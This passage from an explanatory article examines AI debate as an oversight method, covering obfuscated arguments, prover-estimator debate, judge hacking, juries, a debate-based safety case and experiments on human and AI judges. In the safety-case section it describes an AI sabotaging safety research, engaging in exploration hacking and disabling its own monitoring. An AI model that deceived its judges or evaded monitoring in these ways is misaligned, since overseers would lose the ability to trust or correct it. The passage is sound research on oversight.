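| Wrong after the debate | 44 | 7 | 193 |

The judge is equally good in the first two columns, with a detection rate of 80% and a false overturn rate of about 0.5%. The overturn rate falls because there are fewer errors to find. The stubborn judge has the same 1.3% overturn rate but leaves almost all the errors in place.

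### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime example, B always knew which half contained the false count. The 2018 theorem guarantees this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong somewhere but be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

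Suppose debater A supports a false answer with an argument that works only if all 100 of its subclaims are true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. If debater B has to pick one to attack, it will find the false one only 1% of the time, so A nearly always wins. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument whose flaws nobody can find, because a sound argument with 100 true subclaims would look the same.

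*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed an earlier repair. Under its rules, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, which loses much of the saving that made debate attractive.

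Prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, still narrows the dispute but changes the debaters' roles. The prover, A, breaks its answer into subclaims. The estimator, B, assigns each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw in A's answer. A then chooses a subclaim and argues that B's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

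In the example with 100 subclaims, B can give each one a 99% chance of being true. If A picks one at random and says that 99% is too low, A gains nothing on average, because the subclaim will turn out to be true 99 times in 100, as B estimated. B's small doubts about each subclaim still amount to a large doubt about the whole argument. If the subclaims were independent, the chance that all 100 were true would be about 37%.

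But B could say the same about an honest argument in which all 100 subclaims are true. A would then have to win by proving that 99% should have been 100%. The method therefore protects an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion. An argument that needs only 60 of its 100 subclaims to be true is stable, because lowering each from 100% to 99% makes almost no difference. Similarly, a programmer can run many overlapping tests so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

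Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win if its argument is stable and its subclaims are solvable. They also prove that an honest estimator with roughly as much computing power as a dishonest prover can beat it on average, even if the argument is unstable. The method will therefore reject some correct answers whose only available arguments are unstable. In the terms used for courts and laboratories, this raises the false overturn rate to protect the detection rate.

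An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the mistake. Building a stable argument is also difficult. One way is to give each subclaim several independent pieces of evidence and go with the majority. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone who doesn't work on debate, examines what happens if the evidence isn't independent. For example, five tests based on the same misreading of a specification could all pass while the program was wrong. The method's inventors had already acknowledged that the method can't verify independence.

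*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers another way around the problem, in which the opponent picks at random among the subclaims that could change the final answer. The opponent needs to know which subclaims those are, but not which ones are false. The paper also proves a limit on what this kind of debate can settle efficiently if people only answer the questions put to them.

### Mistakes that a debater can rely on

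Even a debate that narrows perfectly can end with a wrong verdict if the judge gets the last step wrong. Suppose a judge thinks that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. There are 25 primes from 1 to 100, but A says there are 26 and counts 91 as the extra one. Each time the range is split in half, B correctly points to the half with the false count, until only 91 is left and the judge sides with A. This judge is right about the other 99 numbers, but A can win every time by putting the false claim at 91.

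That mistake is easy to fix if B can continue, because the judge can multiply 7 by 13. More serious mistakes survive further argument, such as those caused by a strong prior belief or a habit of trusting confident speakers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) looks for such weaknesses by varying only the style of each debate turn while keeping its facts and conclusion fixed.

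Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. On this view, the judge's accuracy matters most on the claims it judges worst, since a debater could steer towards them. A judge with a high average score on ordinary questions may still make a few exploitable mistakes, and training gives the debaters a reason to look for them.

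Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia entry, reviews his theorem and later versions of it. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. A debater would have to fool at least three of them with the same claim.

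But by the same arithmetic, if each judge has an 80% chance of getting a claim wrong, the majority will be right only about 6% of the time. Adding more judges with the same bias makes the wrong verdict more likely. Voudouris and colleagues recognize this danger, which is why the jury has to be diverse. Copies of one AI model are unlikely to be diverse enough, and even different models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury and found no reliable benefit from simply adding AI judges.

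How a jury combines its opinions also matters. *RoPoLL*, a study of juries of AI models, shows that a single corrupted judge can distort an ordinary average by any amount. A more robust average can tolerate corruption in up to half of the jury. It helps against a few faulty judges, but not against a mistake that most of the jury shares.

### What the theorems assume about the judge

The theorems about debate assume a judge who answers small questions correctly, and prove that debate can extend this ability to large ones. None of them proves that a person will recognize the truth.

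| Result | Assumption about the AI systems | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Both debaters have unlimited computing power | Follows a suitable fast procedure without mistakes |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | The honest debater has realistic limits; a dishonest one may have far more power | Human answers define what is correct |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | The estimator has roughly as much power as the prover | Human answers define what is correct |

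*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) draws attention to the assumption in the last two rows that human answers define what is correct. Under this assumption, people can't be systematically wrong about the small questions. That may be reasonable when the question is which of two summaries is clearer, but for a factual question it rules out by assumption the error that a judge-hacking debater would exploit.

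Zhang and colleagues instead allow for human mistakes, in a setting where one AI system defends a claim and a person checks parts of it. Their guarantees hold if there is a known limit on how often a check passes a false claim and on how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, whatever happened earlier, its chance of passing ten in a row is at most about 0.1%. But if the person makes a mistake on 5% of checks and each mistake leads to a rejection, a true claim will pass all ten only about 60% of the time.

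The two limits have to come from outside the theorem. A random check of a schedule against fixed records has a known chance of finding a conflict, but nobody has a comparable figure for how likely a person is to see through a misleading argument about economics.

The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty because it lets the designer choose a judge suited to the problem, whereas real overseers must use the judges they have. Judges may also need some minimum level of ability to benefit from debate, a suggestion by Irving and Amanda Askell that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected an AI model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates. Such a model could copy people's systematic errors and add some of its own.

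### What a safety case needs besides accurate verdicts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does safety research inside an AI company. The worry is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four parts:

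- the system has become good at the debate game;
- a system that is good at the game is mostly honest;
- the system stays honest while the company uses it;
- the setting can tolerate some mistakes.

Accurate verdicts mainly support the second part. The first also depends on what the debaters try during training. Debaters are rewarded only for arguments they make, so if an opponent never raises the objection that would expose a certain kind of sabotage, even an excellent judge won't teach it to do so. Buhl and colleagues therefore call for exploration guarantees, or some assurance that training has covered the strategies that matter. Exploration hacking, in which a system deliberately avoids certain strategies in training, would undermine the case while every recorded verdict looked sound.

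For the third part, the company would keep training the system during use, penalizing dishonest answers. Some bad answers would get through before training corrected them, so this works only if a few bad answers can't do great damage. According to a post about the sketch, that is a reasonable assumption for a system used inside a company, as long as the system isn't extremely superhuman and the computing environment is secure.

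The fourth part also depends on that assumption, because debate can at best limit the average error rate. If 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, a research team might be able to tolerate 100 mistakes that it can later find and repair, but not if any one of them might let the system disable its own monitoring. A dishonest system could also be right 99% of the time and give its wrong answers where they do the most harm.

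Buhl and colleagues also say it is unclear whether debate will work when the debaters have limited computing power, as all real ones do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in older safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Continued training addresses part of this criticism, but it can correct only the failures that a debater raises and the judge accepts.

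## Does AI debate correct judges who start out wrong?

A safety case built on debate needs judges who give up wrong answers and keep right ones. Researchers can measure the detection rate d and the false overturn rate f by recording each judge's answer before and after the arguments.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments with language models mostly compared final accuracy. Carro and colleagues summarize three of them. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker AI judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges.

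A judge who can't see the text could still understand the answer, and the debaters can supply the missing passages. An overseer of an advanced AI system, however, may have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges without hiding a text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone.

### People who read one debate

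Carro and colleagues tested people on ten scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Participants first stated a general belief, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again.

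Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and was not allowed to concede. In one debate about US policy in the 1970s, the debater with the true statement argued that a ban on supersonic passenger flights had restricted a real market, citing Concorde. Its opponent argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't work yet. In the consultancy condition, a single copy of Claude argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned, and participants could ask it questions.

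The study had 507 participants. Working back from the published percentages gives these counts for the people who answered the same question twice:

| Group | People | Wrong answers corrected (d) | Right answers lost (f) | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judging alone | 92 | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) | 52.0% → 63.0% |
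| Debate, before a discussion with AI judges | 105 | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 50.5% → 54.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged alone, a statistically significant gain. But this group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more errors to correct than the others. People who later joined a discussion had first read the same kind of debate and answered alone, so their answers can be included too. Across all 324 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 percentage points is probably a better guide to the effect of debate than the 16 points in the main result.

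Final accuracy alone is weak evidence for debate. It was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 24 points. The direction of the changes is more convincing. Among people who judged alone, 35% of wrong answers changed but only 11% of right ones did, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of people's wrong answers as debate did, but people also abandoned 44% of their right ones. They seem to have followed the adviser almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Debate's advantage was that people kept more of their right answers. The earlier image experiments had similar results.

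Among people who judged alone, debate corrected wrong answers about as often for those with a false general belief (13 of 36) as for those with a true one (6 of 18). People with the false belief were still only 44% accurate after the debate.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4% (confidence interval 49% to 67%), compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers to related questions, but the interval includes 50.6%, so there may have been no transfer.

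### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite sources, including misinformation that supported the false side.

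| Condition and judges | Wrong answers corrected (d) | Right answers lost (f) | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Debate, skeptical | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Consultancy, skeptical | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) | 59.3% → 64.3% |

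Overall, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. As in the study by Carro and colleagues, judges corrected about the same share of their wrong answers with both methods (45% with debate and 46% with consultancy), but switched away from fewer of their right answers after debate (15%) than after consultancy (31%).

The comparison was not randomized. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore selected and had more practice, which may have exaggerated debate's advantage. Each method had 448 sessions, but each person judged several claims, so the results are less certain than 448 independent judgments would make them. The newer study found the same pattern with each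 person judging only one debate or consultancy, so selection and practice are less likely to be the whole explanation.

### When debate would add errors

Both studies used questions on which people were wrong at least a third of the time before the debate. With better first answers, debate could do harm. Rearranging the earlier condition for reducing errors gives the break-even value of e, the share of first answers that are wrong:

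e = f / (d + f)

The break-even point is 25% at the rates from the COVID-19 debates and 31% at the rates for all 324 debate readers in the newer study. If a smaller share of first answers were wrong, and d and f stayed the same, debate would make judges less accurate. For example, at the COVID-19 rates, an overseer who was wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions would correct 45 of those errors but abandon 137 right answers, leaving 192 errors.

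People might hold on to right answers better when they know the subject well, which would lower f. But judges' confidence made little difference in the COVID-19 debates. Judges abandoned 13% of the right answers they were most confident about and 12% of those they were least confident about. Nobody has yet shown how f changes when judges are real experts.

### An adviser that is usually right

Consultancy in these experiments is an easy baseline to beat because the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A judge who always agreed with it would score about 50%. In practice, people ask an AI system for its best answer, and a good system is usually right. If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts all its answers also scores 75%.

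In the COVID-19 results, the accuracy of judges in consultancy depended heavily on whether the adviser was right. Judges ended up right in 84% of consultancies where the adviser argued for the truth and 37% where it argued for the false answer. If the adviser were right 75% of the time, these rates would give an overall accuracy of 72%, slightly better than the 70% after debate. If it were right 90% of the time, they would give 79%. Judges who knew that the adviser was reliable would probably follow it more often and do better still.

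*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer, as the baseline. Its 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They first answered alone, then chatted with the model and answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the chat.

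| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 55% |
| After the chat, without arguments for both sides | 69% |
| After the chat, with arguments for both sides | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Talking to the model helped people, but on average they still did worse than if they had accepted its answer. Seeing both arguments made them follow the model less. In an unplanned analysis, it also made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The overall difference between 69% and 73% was not statistically significant.

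The overall average could easily obscure a benefit here, because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A 16-point improvement on those would raise overall accuracy by just 4 points, yet those are the questions for which an overseer needs a safeguard. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with AI judges, but also lower accuracy when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues did not find that drop in accuracy with people.

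Participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a system that could keep a false story consistent.

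An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging: people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

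### Confirmation bias in AI oversight

Confirmation bias, which probably contributed to the false match in Rhode Island, could also weaken oversight of AI, because people who see an AI system's answer first may look for evidence that it is right. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary evidence.

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

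Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people may have treated each one they verified as support for the conclusion. Some of the evidence they found online may also have been misleading, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of bias.

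Ten other people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small for a firm comparison, but the AI's answer may have held some good researchers back.

An AI developer could hide which answer the system prefers and show the judge a debate between both answers. But Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may guess which one the system prefers anyway. If the question is whether a capable AI system is trustworthy, everyone knows what the system would say, and the people assessing it may already expect it to be right.

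### AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to several AI models. These are the results for the larger commercial models, without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Wrong answers corrected (d) | Right answers lost (f) | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) | 86.4% → 84.8% |
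| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) | 91.8% → 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) | 92.9% → 96.0% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. All five judges corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than they lost of their right ones, but three still became less accurate because they started with so few errors. Claude Sonnet 4 lost right answers at about the same rate as the people who judged alone, but debate led to a net 12 more errors for Claude and 15 fewer for those people. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 63% of its errors, the highest share of any judge, but its accuracy did not improve.

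The researchers also tested judges that start out wrong most of the time, by telling models to hold a false general belief, for example that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 started with 26 right answers out of 198. After the debates it had abandoned 23 of them and corrected only 13 of its 172 errors, so its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. When it was given a true belief instead, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so in both cases debate moved the model towards the belief it had been given.

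These two changes were small enough to be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared when Claude judged a related question and when it judged as part of a panel. GPT-5.2 also got worse with a false belief, falling from 16.7% to 5.6%. Other models resisted the belief better after a debate, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o from 17.7% to 26.8%.

The debaters had to argue from the general belief on their side, which may have helped Claude see which statement fitted its instructions. Those instructions told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The experiment may therefore have measured how models follow conflicting instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

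Under consultancy, Claude's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it started with a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% when it started with a true one. Like the human judges, it often followed a single adviser, whether toward the right answer or away from it.

Small open models strongly preferred the argument they read first. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order preference. Developers can detect this preference by showing a model each debate in both orders.

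Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and its accuracy after debate was up to 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a background. These figures cover only final accuracy, so we can't tell from them how many wrong answers the debates corrected.

The judge's existing knowledge may explain some of the disagreement between studies. A judge that can't see a text gets new information from debaters who quote it, whereas the models Carro and colleagues tested probably had most of the relevant facts already. How much better the debaters are than the judge may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found no benefit on code and logic tasks when the model raising objections was no better than the judge at recognizing right answers.

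### Voting and discussion

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already read debates into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterward. When confident people's votes counted for more, these figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

Majority-vote accuracy rose by about 19 points, while the judges' individual accuracy rose by 13, because a majority vote exaggerates any difference from 50%. If three independent judges each improve from 46% to 59%, their majority improves from 44% to 63%, which is almost exactly what happened. Voting was still useful, since it turned a modest individual advantage into a larger one.

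Judges became more confident after discussing a debate with one another, but not measurably more accurate. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. An overseer would be mistaken to take the extra confidence as a sign of better judgment.

Discussion pushed AI judges toward the majority's view. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, judges in the minority gave in to the majority 54% of the time. Accuracy under that rule fell from 49% to 44%, but the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, which may explain much of the drop.

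Judges who had the right answer were no better at resisting this pressure. On the three-judge Claude panels, 26% of outnumbered judges who were right gave up the right answer, while 18% of those who were wrong adopted it. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the hope that truth has an advantage in argument.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the seven judges came from several different models, but slightly lowered it when they were seven copies of Claude. This fits the argument that juries need diverse members. However, the judges on the mixed panel also had different invented personal backgrounds, so we don't know whether the models or the backgrounds caused the improvement.

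### Can confidence tell an overseer which verdicts to trust?

With human judges, an overseer might be able to accept confident verdicts and send the rest for more checking. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, about 61% of people's final answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. However, only 28% of answers met that threshold.

Consultancy, in which the AI has no opponent, raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, the largest increase for any single-judge method, while their accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues measured this mismatch between confidence and accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335,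 which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

When Claude was a judge with an assigned false belief, it was more confident in answers that fitted that belief. Its few correct answers were therefore usually the ones it was least confident in, so filtering out low-confidence answers would have removed them first.

### How close are these tests to real oversight?

The researchers deliberately chose questions that about half of the participants would get wrong, which gave them enough right and wrong first answers to measure both d and f. As a result, most of the evidence about people comes from the range of starting accuracy where debate has the most room to help. The results from AI judges show what can happen outside that range.

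The groups are small once we divide people by their first answer. For the 92 people who judged alone, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 24% to 49%, and for f from 4% to 24%. These ranges are so wide that debate could be an excellent safeguard for judges who are usually right or could do them considerable harm. The third debate group's f was 26%, more than twice that of the others, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact rate.

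The questions were also much simpler than those an overseer of advanced AI would face. Participants chose between two short factual statements that they could have checked online if the rules had allowed it. None had to follow a long proof or decide whether a large program was safe. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts check them. At least one of the general beliefs they counted as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is true only under some definitions of "organ".

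The debaters may have been unusually bad at defending falsehoods. Recchia and colleagues note that a model trained to be truthful may not argue well for an answer it knows is wrong. A model trained to win debates, or one with its own reasons to deceive, might persuade judges to abandon more correct answers. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the statements were assigned in advance, their experiment measures how judges do on average, not how they do on claims a debater would choose to exploit their weaknesses.

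## When does an AI critic help a weaker judge?

In the debates that people judged, the researchers assigned the sides, so one AI debater always had to defend a false statement. In the proposer-critic format, one model, the proposer, answers a question, and the critic, which has no assigned side, agrees or disagrees with the answer. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is right.

The natural comparison is open consultancy, which has no critic. Neither method forces a model to argue for an answer it rejects, so any difference in the judge's verdicts should come from the critic.

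### Results for five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In the puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and produce a missing grid exactly. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the hard part is checking the answer. Each pairing used a stronger model as both proposer and critic, and a weaker one as judge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

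Accuracy can make a lazy judge look good. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge that always agrees with the proposer scores 60% without catching a single error. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. It starts with an F1 score for each kind of answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, and a perfect judge scores 1. The judge that always agrees has an F1 of 0.75 for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

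The table combines the paper's error rates with the macro-F1 scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same experiments. Each arrow runs from the consultancy result to the debate result, and the error rates are shares of all answers judged.

| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Wrong answers endorsed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
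| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 → 0.906 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 → 0.773 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 → 0.833 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 → 0.791 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 → 0.739 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

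Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in those three pairings, which counts against the suspicion of a commenter on the post that macro-F1 favored debate.

In those pairings, the share of all answers that were wrong but endorsed by the judge fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The larger Qwen proposer was wrong on only about 26% of problems, so this drop meant that its judge went from endorsing roughly 61% of the wrong answers to 33%.

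This improvement looks larger because debate is compared with a method that makes judges more gullible. The results for Opus show what happened as the judge saw more of the argument.

| What the Opus judge saw | Wrong answers endorsed | Right answers rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 16.0% | 21.0% | 37.0% |
| The answer and the proposer's defense | 27.7% | 2.5% | 30.3% |
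| The full debate | 18.5% | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The proposer's defense helped the judge recognize right answers but also led it to accept more wrong ones. Adding the critic removed most of those extra mistakes. Debate led to by far the fewest errors overall, but the judge still accepted slightly more wrong answers than when it saw the answer alone.

The gains also depend on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and come up with its own checks, which made the Qwen judge worse at consultancy. With simpler instructions, debate's advantage in that pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

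### Two conditions for a useful critic

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone wasn't enough to make debate help.

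Changing the judge gave a similar result. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, which was also the critic, raised the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy from 0.692 to 0.805. The score after debate hardly changed, so the gap between the two methods shrank from 14 points to 3.

According to the researchers, the judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. One programming problem was to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. With three points the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program would accept a request for 3. When the Qwen judge saw only the program, it ran the examples from the problem, found that they worked and endorsed the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge recalculated it, made up a three-point test and saw that the program failed.

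On another problem, by contrast, the gpt-oss judge rejected a valid criticism. The program printed 4 instead of 1 when its input was zero, and the critic raised that case. The judge incorrectly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and endorsed it with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For the smaller Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. In the three successful pairings, it was at least 88% with both methods. No person has checked how reliable these labels are.

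The evidence for this condition is weaker than for the critic's superior ability. The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so we can't tell from the results whether checking matters on its own. Even the successful judges may have often copied the critic, since their scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's.

In the later post, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect the judge was "rubber stamping" the critic. Copying may explain only part of the drop, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge might have failed anyway. Even a judge that mainly copies a better-informed critic will improve, as long as the critic is honest.

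Honest critics also make mistakes. Across the code pairings, critics objected to a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% for puzzles. The researchers suggest that a critic can easily misdescribe a program's behavior in a way that sounds plausible to a judge that isn't running it. In a puzzle, the judge can check a false rule against several examples.

### One critique was enough

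After the critic's opening, the proposer and critic had two rounds to reply to each other. These rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings, where judges gave the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. In the larger Qwen pairing, the extra rounds changed 36 of 976 verdicts and slightly increased errors. The rebuttals also raised the cost of a debate between Opus models from $0.76 to $1.55 per puzzle.

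If the judge's verdict on the answer alone is the initial judgment and the critic's opening is the challenge, the net correction was about 17 percentage points for Opus, 15 for Gemini, 10 for the larger Qwen pairing and 2.5 for the smaller one. For gpt-oss it was −1.3 points, meaning the critique added more errors than it corrected.

The later post extended the tests to mathematics. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject, including gpt-oss on mathematics. However, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy, 0.746 after debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so an overseer could have done as well by showing it the answer without any argument.

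The commenter also objected that this format is closer to a structured grading tool than to an adversarial debate, because the critic can agree and both models can succeed together. The difference matters more in training, where a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejected an answer could learn to object to everything.

### Training a model with an AI judge

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earned high rewards. For a mathematics problem, a program can set the reward by comparing the answer with an answer key. A research plan has no answer key, and people can't read millions of attempts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge sets the reward instead.

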